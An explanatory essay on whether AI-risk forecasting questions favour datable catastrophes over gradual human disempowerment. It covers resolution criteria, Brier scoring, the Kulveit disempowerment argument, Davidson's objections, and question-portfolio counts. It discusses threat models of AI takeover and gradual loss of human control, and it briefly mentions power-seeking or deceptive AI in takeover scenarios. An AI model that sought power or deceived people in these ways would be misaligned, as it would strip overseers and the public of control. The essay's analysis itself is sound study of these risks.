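# Streetlight bias in AI risk forecasting: why sudden catastrophes get more questions than gradual disempowerment

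## Forecasting questions and two kinds of AI risk

AI risk forecasting assigns probabilities to harms that AI might cause and to developments that might lead to them. Volunteers make these forecasts on public websites, competitors make them in tournaments, and researchers collect them from panels of experts. Streetlight bias is a suspected tendency to ask mostly about harms that are easy to check, such as an AI-caused disaster that kills millions before a given date, and seldom about harms that are hard to check, such as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

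### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people will later be able to answer from public facts. On the forecasting website Metaculus, most questions are about whether an event will happen by some date, when it will happen, or what value a quantity will have on a given date. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a question too ambiguous to use, since two people could live through the same decades and disagree about whether it had happened. Its better example is what score the US will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question has an answer, but it is a different question, because a country could be collapsing without its score falling.

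A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules that determine its answer. They specify what counts, by what date and according to which source. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract whose terms forecasters accept by taking part. An administrator later "resolves" the question by applying the text as written wherever possible.

Some forecasting questions can't be clearly resolved. One question was whether Russia would order a general mobilisation by 1 January 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, which the criteria had not properly allowed for, so the administrators could not fairly answer yes or no. Another question, on Russian troops entering Kyiv, depended on whether at least 100 soldiers had entered, and nobody could establish the number. Metaculus now labels a question "Annulled" if its wording proves defective and "Ambiguous" if the facts stay unclear, and doesn't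 score it in either case.

### Platforms, tournaments and panels

Metaculus is a platform: a standing website where any registered user can propose a question. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them, and the site combines everyone's answers into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. (A prediction market does a similar job with trading. People buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability.)

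A forecasting tournament has a set list of questions and public winners. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known one. From 2011 to 2013 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five research programmes compete on more than 200 questions, from the price of Brent crude oil to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, put the top 2 per cent of its forecasters into elite teams each year. These forecasters were the original superforecasters, a word that now covers any generalist with a record of high accuracy in such tournaments.

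In an expert panel, researchers question people chosen for their knowledge of a subject. Tetlock did this in a study published in 2005, collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were wary, so he had to promise them anonymity, which meant that there was no contest and nobody was embarrassed. Experts on a panel can also write the questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts to generate informative questions about AI risk.

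Users and moderators pick the questions on a platform, the intelligence community picked them for IARPA, and researchers usually pick them for a panel. A question portfolio is the whole set of questions on a subject from a platform, tournament or panel. Streetlight bias, if it exists, is a property of the portfolio rather than of any single question, such as one on engineered pandemics.

### Scoring

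This precision makes scoring possible. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance, and that a forecaster who seems to have been wrong can always say that the event nearly happened or eventually will. "Humans will gradually lose control to machines" cannot be scored until someone adds a date and a test.

IARPA's yardstick was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

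Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8. If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the 0.8 and states it has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to certainty would raise the expected score to 0.2, because one time in five the penalty is a full point. More generally, if the true probability is *p* and the stated one is *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Even a perfect forecast of 0.8 should look wrong a fifth of the time, so a single score is weak evidence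 of skill, and the average over many questions is a better measure.

The formula can't score a forecast until the question resolves to 1 or 0. If a question never resolves, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.99 can't be compared for accuracy. A question due in 2070 has nearly the same problem for anyone working now. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) treats this as a tautology: questions about the distant future take many years to resolve, so forecasters get few rounds of predicting, checking and improving.

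A scored forecast is a probability that someone later compares with what happened. Unscored elicitation means asking people for probabilities or judgements that nobody will check against an outcome. It is a legitimate method, but without that check readers lose one way of finding out whom to believe.

### The streetlight

A policeman finds a drunk man looking under a streetlight for keys he dropped somewhere else, in the dark. The man says he is looking there because that is where the light is.

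*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay on the effort to make AI systems do what people want, applies the streetlight story to that effort. It argues that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists work on problems because they are easy, and neglect the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. Applied to forecasting, the criticism would be that question writers ask about AI disasters because they can resolve such questions, and rarely ask about slow losses because nobody knows how to resolve questions about them. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* makes a similar complaint from within forecasting. It argues that forecasters give very precise answers to questions decision-makers never asked, when the harder problem for decision-makers is working out which events matter at all.

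The charge of streetlight bias could fail in three ways. A count of the questions might show that forecasting portfolios don't favor sudden disasters. They might favor them for good reason, because sudden disasters are the greater danger. Or the imbalance might be real but harmless, because nobody uses these forecasts to set priorities.

### Sudden catastrophe and slow loss

A discrete catastrophe is a harm that happens as a datable event. For example, somebody might use an AI system to design a pathogen that kills a hundred million people within a year. Such an event suits forecasting questions because it has a date and a death toll. Much of the writing on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity never recovers) has described catastrophes of this kind. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord,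 who reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event, "the point where we failed".

Gradual disempowerment has no such moment. The term comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

The gradual disempowerment argument starts from the view that modern societies treat people tolerably well because their institutions depend on them. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and, in a democracy, their votes. Songs and ideologies die out without people's attention. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay about reactions to the gradual disempowerment paper, Kulveit mostly emphasizes this dependence on human participation, which is less visible than voting and consumer choice. On this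 view, it keeps institutions roughly in line with human interests even when nobody is consciously steering them.

AI then removes the need for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that AI becomes more competitive than people in one function after another, including labour, decision-making, art and even companionship. Their argument doesn't require a sudden leap in capability or a conspiracy among machines. Each replacement can be sensible. A company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty loses business to one that doesn't, and over time people who give in to this pressure replace those who resist it.

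When institutions no longer need people, they also lose the incentive to serve them. In the paper's clearest example, a state that used to depend on taxes on its citizens' labour comes to depend on taxes on AI profits instead, and so has little reason to make sure that those citizens have a say.

A loss in one domain might be tolerable if people could use the others to repair it, for instance by passing laws to protect human jobs. The argument therefore depends heavily on its next step, that the losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people use their growing wealth to shift policy and public opinion in their favour, which lets them grow richer still. AI may also give states unprecedented influence over culture, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. The paper uses this to explain why people might notice the process and still be unable to stop it, because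 the tools they would have used no longer work.

The result, on this account, would be global and permanent, and could plausibly include extinction, because human flourishing takes many resources. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, described a grim version of the last stage in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The resources that support a group of humans might instead run millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally better, and keeping the "legacy" humans going would start to look irresponsible. According to the interview, this outcome is possible even if every AI system faithfully follows its operator's instructions.

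The strength of each link in this chain of mechanisms is a matter of judgement, and the end of the chain is hard to define exactly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). Permanent disempowerment requires that surviving humans have lost that influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The scale is conceptual shorthand, and no instrument measures it. Whether humans have lost every means of regaining influence also depends on what happens in the future, so people living through the process could disagree in good faith about whether it had already finished.

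### Where the two overlap

Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes fast from slow risks differently. In what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event leads to extinction or irreversible decline. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

She illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated images and text have made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and mass surveillance has spread through both democracies and autocracies. A society might survive any one of these problems, but if it faced all of them at once, a modest shock could spread from one weakened system to the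 next.

Kasirzadeh's scenario differs somewhat from Kulveit's because it involves things breaking down, whereas firms and ministries might still work very well after humanity is disempowered, but no longer for its benefit.

Her definition shows that a slow process can end in a sudden event. The collapse after 2040 would have a date and probably a death toll, and a question about mass deaths from AI might well count it, provided the resolution criteria allowed a crisis with so many causes to be attributed to AI. But the same question would give little warning during the earlier years, when people could still act.

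Gradual disempowerment may also include datable events. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat the public as passive. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, and hardly anybody resists. But people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike, and Hollywood's writers have struck for rules on its use. Jedlička therefore expects paths that branch, reverse or jump. A perfectly smooth decline does seem the least likely version, although he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt, but they assume that AI-equipped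 security forces would contain it.

However, the overlap is only partial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also allows for permanent disempowerment through gradual institutional change alone, without a civilisation-scale catastrophe. In that case, every question about an AI catastrophe could resolve "No" year after year while humans gradually lost their influence.

### Who would actually lose power?

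The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment would leave everybody without power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he describes as very rough, he grants that human wages may vanish but points out that humans own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition may push those down to subsistence, or governments can tax them. He expects people with money to keep deciding which cultural products sell. He also expects presidents and chief executives to have strong reasons to keep their power, and truthful AI advisers to warn them if they are losing it.

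Davidson expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few humans unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers never wanted. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite a solution to the technical problem of alignment is about ten times less likely than such a concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that gradual problems leave time to study and fix them as they emerge, which is a reason to work on sudden ones first.

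Defenders of the thesis reply that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it. Shareholders whose work nobody needs rely entirely on courts and police that can now operate without them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point about legal protection. Institutions can shield a weak party by making conflict harmful to a strong one, but whether they last depends on that harm staying large relative to what the AI can produce. If the laws still hold after humans have lost their leverage, someone or something must be enforcing them, and the outcome depends on whether that enforcer is on humanity's side. People can also keep power in name only. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them.

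This reply works fairly well against the hope that ordinary people could live indefinitely on dividends and redistributed taxes. It also weakens the case for waiting, since a population that has lost its leverage would struggle to fix anything. It does less to explain how the few dozen people at the top would lose control. The royal example is also mixed evidence, since English kings accepted a ceremonial role only after Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. But when Davidson tried to build the best version of the thesis himself, he found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined some twenty leading AI companies competing fiercely, and a public that comes to tolerate AI systems pursuing worthless ends because it benefits from doing so. In this scenario, the people who see the problem are a shrinking minority who keep some control for a while.

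This dispute matters less for forecasting than one might expect. Davidson accepts that a small elite could end up with nearly all the power through ordinary competition and cultural drift, without anyone trying to seize it. That outcome would involve no coup whose date could be forecast, so question writers would have much the same trouble with it as with the disempowerment of everyone.

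## How the rules for a good question favour sudden events

Anyone who wants a computer to write forecasting questions has to spell out what makes a question good. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) printed the full instructions they gave to language models for writing, checking and resolving questions. Several are written as if by a Metaculus administrator preparing a tournament, so they are probably a fair guide to what human editors also look for.

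### From idea to published question

The process starts with a "seed", usually a news article. One model turns each seed into a few rough questions, another adds definitions and resolution criteria, and others grade the result for quality, ambiguity and ease of resolution. A question needs the top grade on all three. In autumn 2025 the team started from 2,500 seeds and got 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 (about 11 per cent) survived the grading and the removal of duplicates.

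Bosse and colleagues tell the model to define every important term, such as what counts as a meeting in a question on whether Putin and Zelensky will meet. When a concept is too big to define, the model may pick one part to stand for the whole. In their example, it asks about the firing of more than ten missiles within 24 hours instead of a war between China and Taiwan, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war". This works fairly well for wars, since a war over Taiwan without missiles is hard to imagine. No single part is as reliable a sign of a loss of human influence. The loss could show up in wages, in elections or in what people read, and any one of these might look normal while the others worsened.

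A question also needs a source that will exist on the day it resolves. A series published every year qualifies, but the model has to avoid questions that depend on a one-off report, such as whether global AI investment will pass $150 billion according to Gartner or McKinsey, because those firms may never publish the figure. The model needn't name a source in advance if one is certain to exist. The example given is the death of the Dalai Lama, which every major newspaper would report.

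This exemption may favour sudden events more than any other rule does. A disaster that killed millions of people would be widely reported, and its absence is just as easy to confirm. Bosse and colleagues point out that everybody would hear about a US attack on Greenland, so silence is good evidence that there hasn't been one. Silence is much weaker evidence about technical matters or the bureaucratic ones that would make up much of gradual disempowerment, and they found such questions among the hardest to resolve.

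Every question in the batch had to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A window that short excludes most of what people fear from AI, whether fast or slow. Extending it to 2050 helps with catastrophes, because the question can resolve on whether the event happens by then. A slow process may be only half finished by the deadline, so the question writer also needs to set a threshold.

Slow trends suit threshold questions fairly well, because unemployment and trust in government are already measured as numbers and the question writer can choose any cut-off. Bosse and colleagues advise the model that it is often more interesting to ask whether a particular event will happen than whether a count will pass some figure. For example, they prefer asking whether the US drug regulator will approve a specific drug to asking how many drugs it will approve. But this is only advice, and many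 of their questions are numerical, such as one on coal's share of US electricity generation.

The next test works against questions about catastrophes. A reasonable forecast should fall between 5 and 95 per cent, ideally between 30 and 70, and two good forecasters should be able to differ by at least 20 percentage points. A question on whether AI will kill a million people by the end of the year would fail this test. The writer could lower the death toll until the answer became uncertain, but the question would then be about an industrial accident. The threshold in a question about a slow trend can be adjusted without changing the subject. If wages make up 55 per cent of national income, a question with a cut-off at 54 per cent is still about wages.

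There is a sensible reason for the rule, which is that very unlikely events reveal little about who forecasts well. Suppose, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere does in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, that the yearly chance of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe is 2 per cent. In a quiet year, someone who forecasts 0.02 gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and someone who forecasts zero gets a perfect 0. The complacent forecaster will look slightly better until a catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. Even in that year the two scores are close, at 0.96 and 1. (Bosse and colleagues also meant to discard any question with a forecast below 2 or above 98 per cent, but so few fell outside those limits that they left them in.)

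Lastly, the model must assess the risk of a dispute by estimating whether ten people who read the question and the source would broadly agree on the answer. A human should also be able to resolve the question in about ten minutes. Questions about a slow loss of control do poorly on these tests, because people can agree on every published fact about a country and still disagree about whether its citizens are in charge.

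If question writers applied all these rules strictly, they would publish hardly any questions on AI catastrophes. Bosse and colleagues' batch was mostly about regulation, US policy, markets, diplomacy and court cases, and none of its twelve topic groups was about AI. Questions on catastrophes exist because organisers make exceptions when so much is at stake, accepting probabilities close to zero and waits of several decades. Organisers find it harder to relax the rules on definitions and sources, because forecasters would then not know what they were forecasting. As a result, the rules can still favour catastrophes over slow losses.

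### Two draft questions

Two drafts on AI risk make the difference easier to see. One is about mass deaths:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035 (UTC), will an AI system be a proximate cause of at least one million human deaths within any twelve months?

The other is about gradual disempowerment:

> By 31 December 2035 (UTC), will humans have lost most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI has replaced human participation?

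| Test | Mass deaths | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Passes on "deaths"; "proximate cause" needs work | Fails: "influence" has no agreed meaning |
| Source certain to exist | Passes: news media and health agencies would report it | Fails: no regular publication gives the answer |
| Deadline | Passes | Fails: the loss has no date |
| Threshold | Passes | Fails: "most" of a quantity that nobody measures |
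| Uncertain answer | Fails for forecasters who put it below 5 per cent | Could pass |
| Low risk of dispute | Passes, except on the cause | Fails |

The mass-deaths draft is imperfect. If a terrorist used a chatbot for one step out of twenty in making a pathogen, people could argue for years about whether the chatbot was a proximate cause. But everybody would agree that the deaths had happened.

A competent editor could fix the second draft by asking, for example, whether wages and salaries will make up less than 40 per cent of GDP in at least ten G20 members in 2035, according to official national accounts. That version passes, at least with a well-chosen threshold, but it now measures wages rather than disempowerment. The answer could be yes even if people lived comfortably on dividends and still ran their governments, as Tom Davidson expects at least some of them to do. It could also be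 no after people had lost power, if states kept wages up by paying people to do jobs in which they decided nothing.

### Turning a slow harm into an event

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* contains an example of this kind of rescue. An expert described a "warning shot" in which AI denies many people control over their lives in some important administrative domain, for instance by blacklisting them. In the expert's scenario, this causes significant harm and the response is insufficient, perhaps a crude workaround or "security theater".

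The researchers turned this into a question with the reference number CX30 and the title "Administrative disempowerment warning shot". It resolves positively if at least one of the following happens by 2030:

- In one country in one year, AI systems keep at least 1 per cent of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year or more, or keep domestic entities from assets worth at least 0.5 per cent of GDP for the same period.
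- In a liberal democracy, AI systems prevent at least 5 per cent of citizens of voting age from taking part in a national election, either by stopping them from voting or by throwing out their votes.
- In one country in one year, AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3 per cent of residents for at least three months, through travel bans or by revoking documents such as passports and driving licences.
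- In one country in one year, AI systems restrict access to the internet, or to lawful parts of it, for more than 10 per cent of the population for at least three months.
- In one country, AI systems legally restrict the access of more than 5 per cent of citizens to certain kinds or areas of housing or employment for at least a year.

Most of these thresholds come with a real figure for comparison. About 2.5 per cent of the US voting-age population cannot vote because of a criminal conviction, which is half the threshold for elections. The US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016, well under 0.1 per cent of the population, so the 3 per cent threshold is very high.

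This is careful work, and CX30 was one of the most informative questions in the study. But it leaves out the expert's clause about an insufficient response. The expert was presumably worried that nobody would manage to put things right. As written, the question would resolve positively even if a government discovered that a faulty fraud detector had frozen a million accounts, apologised, compensated everybody and banned the software.

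The criteria also don't distinguish between AI that takes power from people and AI that some people use against others. If a dictator had software cancel the passports of an ethnic minority, CX30 would probably resolve positively, even though the dictator would have gained influence. The criteria don't name a source either, so somebody would have to find out how many people in each country had lost access to their money, and then decide whether an AI system or the bank's managers were responsible.

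Most importantly, every criterion in CX30 concerns exclusion, and none covers culture. People could be gradually disempowered while keeping their accounts, passports and votes, and the question would resolve negatively. It would also resolve negatively if AI systems shut half a per cent of people in every country out of their savings each year.

It would be unfair to fault the report for this. It appeared in 2024, before the paper that introduced the term "gradual disempowerment", and CX30 was meant to show whether extinction had become more likely. The interviewers had also asked experts to name plausible events that would change their minds, which began to frame the harm as an event before anyone drafted the criteria.

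Another question in the same study is closer to a gradual decline. An expert imagined powerful AI systems wrecking democracies and other institutions while people failed to respond or didn't care. The researchers required both a highly capable AI system, defined by test scores, skill at a video game and $100 million in revenue, and at least one sign of social decline. The signs include a fall of 15 percentage points in the share of Americans who have friends or relatives to count on, and a fall of 30 per cent in trust in the police, the political system or the courts in EU countries that belong to the OECD. Another is a net shift of at least two million people from democratic to autocratic rule, according to V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on democracy.

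Forecasters can write such questions because data on these slow variables is published regularly. The weak point is that the question can resolve positively if a capable AI system exists and trust drops, even if AI didn't cause the drop. Two million people is also a low threshold by the standards of world politics, and one coup in a small country could meet it.

A third expert proposed asking whether levels of friendship, democracy and faith in institutions would all fall below those of 2023. The researchers never wrote criteria for this question. This is only weak evidence of a bias against slow harms, because they left several other ideas unfinished too, including one about an AI system that runs the most profitable company on the New York Stock Exchange.

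### Rigour against relevance

An expert's worry loses some of its meaning when it is turned into resolution criteria. This is one case of a more general trade-off between rigour and relevance, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Short-run questions resolve quickly and cleanly, but people can dispute whether the answers bear on existential risk. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act. They recommend a portfolio that includes both kinds of question.

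Bosse and colleagues instead list relevance to decisions as a "secondary" quality of a good question, while unambiguous resolution, timely resolution and odds that aren't extreme are all "primary". That is reasonable given that they wanted to measure the skill of AI forecasters.

The trade-off Karger and colleagues describe is mainly about waiting, which affects both kinds of risk. A question on human extinction by 2100 is clear, but its answer comes too late to help anyone. A question on gradual disempowerment involves the same wait, and people may still disagree about the answer afterward.

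Sempere treats these two hurdles separately. He lists both permanent disempowerment and an AI catastrophe that kills more than 5 or 95 per cent of humanity under questions that resolve too late. Under imprecise phenomena, he says that his colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level" AI, and that "existential risk" might mean extinction or the loss of much of humanity's potential, which is no easier to define. Even the automation of labour is hard to define. Restaurant owners may design a new kind of restaurant that suits machines instead of replacing waiters one by one, much as portable music players gave people something else to listen to instead of automating concert halls.

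Forecasters can tolerate vague questions and end up forecasting slightly different things, or they can work hard on definitions. Sempere likes a compromise from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, which combined several overlapping questions on a topic into an index. The index captures a fuzzy idea better than any single question can, but it costs more, and forecasters may find a bundle of near-identical questions dull. Sempere thinks some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", remain very ambiguous even with an index.

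Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions*, a companion list on Sempere's website, to get better models of AI progress. The list uses the label "FT" for questions that suit a forecasting tournament and "UF" for those that look like forecasting questions but may be impossible or too difficult to resolve. For the UF questions, it suggests hiring a forecasting group to answer them anyway.

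The UF label doesn't fall mostly on slow events, as it would if the rules consistently favoured sudden ones. One UF question is about the risk of extinction or permanent takeover from the first AI system trained with at least ten times as much computation as GPT-4, and another is about how long automation will take to spread from 15 to 60 per cent of labour. The FT questions include one about the share of GDP that goes to salaries, in years up to 2100, and one about the share of working hours that people will spend overseeing AI models.

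The salary question qualifies partly because a "resolution council", a panel, would settle it by giving its best estimate. The boundary between FT and UF is "fairly arbitrary", according to the list's introduction. Metaculus requires explicit, rigorous questions and would accept fewer, while Manifold, a more relaxed prediction market, would accept more. Whether a slow question is resolvable therefore depends a good deal on how much effort and subjective judgement the organisers will accept.

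### Why the 2022 tournament was about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known tournament on these risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute chose to make the main questions about extinction and catastrophes that fall short of it, although the term "existential risk" also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

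The obvious explanation is that deaths are easier to define. A member of the Institute's staff suggested this when a reader asked, but only as a guess, because they weren't there when the organisers chose the questions. The planning documents are consistent with it. Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who helped run the XPT, had published a proposal with Atanasov that March. It opens with a scenario in which a war kills at least 600 million people, and it has forecasters judge policies by their effect on mortality. The Institute's later *Conditional Trees* study defines extinction as a world population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. A census could in principle check the population figure.

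However, the organisers could have scored a question on permanent disempowerment in the same way as the one on extinction. For long-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, a method Karger and colleagues had set out in the proposal. Forecasters predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, so the organisers can score them within days, without waiting for the outcome. Karger and colleagues recommend the method even for matters that nobody can ever resolve objectively, such as how insightful an explanation is.

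Reciprocal scoring doesn't give forecasters a shared definition. If one group takes "disempowerment" to mean robot rule and the other takes it to mean a low labour share, each has to guess the other's definition as well as its probability estimate. So a question still needs an agreed definition, even when the organisers no longer need a source or a resolution date. It is easy to agree on what extinction means, which makes the staff member's guess plausible.

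### Slow does not mean unresolvable

The main objection is that questions about many slow changes can be resolved. People can check changes in life expectancy, corruption rankings and national borders, for example. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested whether anyone could forecast such changes up to 25 years ahead.

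In 1988, as a sideline to his large study of expert judgement, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, and added 40 on whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Nuclear status required an official declaration backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. A secession counted only if at least one other state recognised it. The last of the 25-year forecasts had come due by 2022.

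The researchers wanted questions of moderate difficulty, so they looked for variables that changed in more than 5 but less than 25 per cent of cases over 25 years. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score for always forecasting a zero chance of change. That forecast scores 1 for each case that changed and 0 for each that didn't, so its average score equals the share of cases that changed.

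| Subject | Horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Border change | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Border change | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Border change | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

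Over 10 and 25 years, the forecasters clearly beat the "no change" rule on both nuclear weapons and borders, but specialists had an advantage only on nuclear weapons. In a 2024 follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured how well the forecasts separated changes from non-changes, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the score on nuclear weapons fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for the others, while the score on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

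On average, the specialists gave Pakistan a 71 per cent chance of testing and declaring nuclear weapons within 25 years, North Korea 72 per cent and India 75 per cent, and all three did. They gave Iran 52 per cent, and it did not. The follow-up adopts the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that borders were harder to forecast because every border dispute has its own history, whereas nuclear proliferation has fairly well-defined preconditions.

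These figures support only limited conclusions. Only four of the 1988 forecasters were nuclear specialists, and the 1997 group had eleven nuclear specialists and nine specialists on borders. They spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with nothing between 0 and 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they posed easy questions in a placid period of history. Still, the study shows that forecasts of slow change can sometimes be scored.

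It helps less with gradual disempowerment, because the variables were slow only in that they rarely changed, and each change was still an event with a date. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006, and seismometers could detect the tests. There were disputes, such as whether to count the border between China and India as changed, but recoding that case only moved the 25-year score for borders from 0.15 to 0.17.

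The Israeli case is closer to the problem. Israel had the bomb long before 1988, as the researchers point out, but had never officially said so. The question was therefore whether it would give up its policy of ambiguity, and it didn't. Anyone who took the negative answer to mean that Israel had no nuclear weapons would have been wrong. Similarly, people could be disempowered for decades without any formal event to mark it. Israel's case at least involved an agreed fact, whether it had warheads, and gradual disempowerment may have no equivalent.

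Disempowerment seems to have no comparable variable. The best candidates, which have regular sources, are the labour share of income, V-Dem's democracy scores and surveys of trust. But each covers only part of the idea, and people who accept the number may not accept it as a sign of disempowerment. The 0-to-1 scale of human agency in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* covers the whole idea, but nobody knows how to measure where we are on it. The rules for a good question still allow a portfolio to include many questions on the partial measures, so a lack of such questions would reflect the question writers' interests or budgets more than what is possible.

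### What cheap AI forecasters would change

Limited budgets are becoming less of an excuse for asking few questions about gradual change. The conditional trees study took more than 20 expert interviews and 75 questions, and it lists the labour cost as a main limitation. Bosse and colleagues generated all their questions in six days. They estimate that about 4 per cent were defective enough to annul, compared with a historical rate of about 8 per cent on Metaculus. A model can draft forty overlapping questions on the labour share as easily as one, which removes much of the expense and boredom that Sempere worried about.

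Good forecasts are getting easier to produce too. On Metaculus questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The difference was a statistical tie, whereas the gap in spring 2025 had been 20 points. But somebody still has to choose a question before a person or a bot can forecast the answer.

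The subject of the questions is fairly easy to change. Bosse and colleagues gave their system news stories and revenue forecasts for large American companies, and it produced questions about current affairs. Somebody could give it Kulveit's paper instead. With the same instructions, though, it would look for a specific event to represent the broader process, as a missile might represent a war, and would probably produce several hundred questions like CX30. Together, these might cover disempowerment better than any one of them could, but they would still leave open how many positive answers amount to it.

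A panel of models could also act as the resolution council and judge every year how much influence humans have left. This would be cheap and probably quite consistent. In Bosse and colleagues' test, three copies of one model agreed on all but 131 of the 1,499 questions. But a human expert who checked a sample of 100 found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled, and the researchers warn that models can make the same mistake together. Those questions had clear criteria. For human influence, there would be no expert's answer to check against, and people who rejected the models' definition of influence would have no reason to accept their verdict.

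## What AI forecasting portfolios actually ask

A count published in 2024 suggests that question writers on public platforms seldom asked about AI catastrophes, even if the rules for a good question favour them. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted 265 AI questions by topic for its conditional trees report, and harms caused by AI were the smallest group.

### The 2024 count

To check whether its 75 questions from interviews covered different topics from those already on forecasting platforms, the Institute gathered 265 platform questions that were tagged, for example, "AI" or "machine learning" and would resolve in 2027 or later. Metaculus and Manifold supplied 253 of them. Manifold has many duplicates and low-quality questions, so the researchers included Manifold questions only if they had at least 50 traders.

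Three staff members independently created between five and ten categories each for the interview questions and put every question into at least one. The researchers then merged these into four broad categories using principal component analysis, a statistical method that shows which categories tend to occur together, and applied the same four to the platform questions. "Acceleration" covers AI capabilities and investment, "alignment" covers safety work in general, and "AI harms" covers damage that AI has done or might do. The fourth category covers social, political and economic causes and effects.

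A question could belong to several categories, so the 265 platform questions received 396 labels. The Institute's headline figures are shares of those labels. The table also gives the share of questions with each label, which is higher.

| Category | Platforms, share of labels | Platforms, share of questions | Interviews, share of labels | Interviews, share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 48% | 72% | 36% | 59% |
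| Social, political, economic | 33% | 49% | 24% | 39% |
| Alignment | 12% | 18% | 20% | 33% |
| AI harms | 7% | 10% | 20% | 33% |

On either measure, the platforms had far more questions about AI's future capabilities than about the damage it might cause. Excluding questions due before 2027 probably made questions about harm look more common than they were, since short-term AI questions tend to be about benchmarks and product releases. The Institute found only two platform questions on AI systems that seek power or deceive people, even though such behavior is standard in scenarios of sudden AI takeover.

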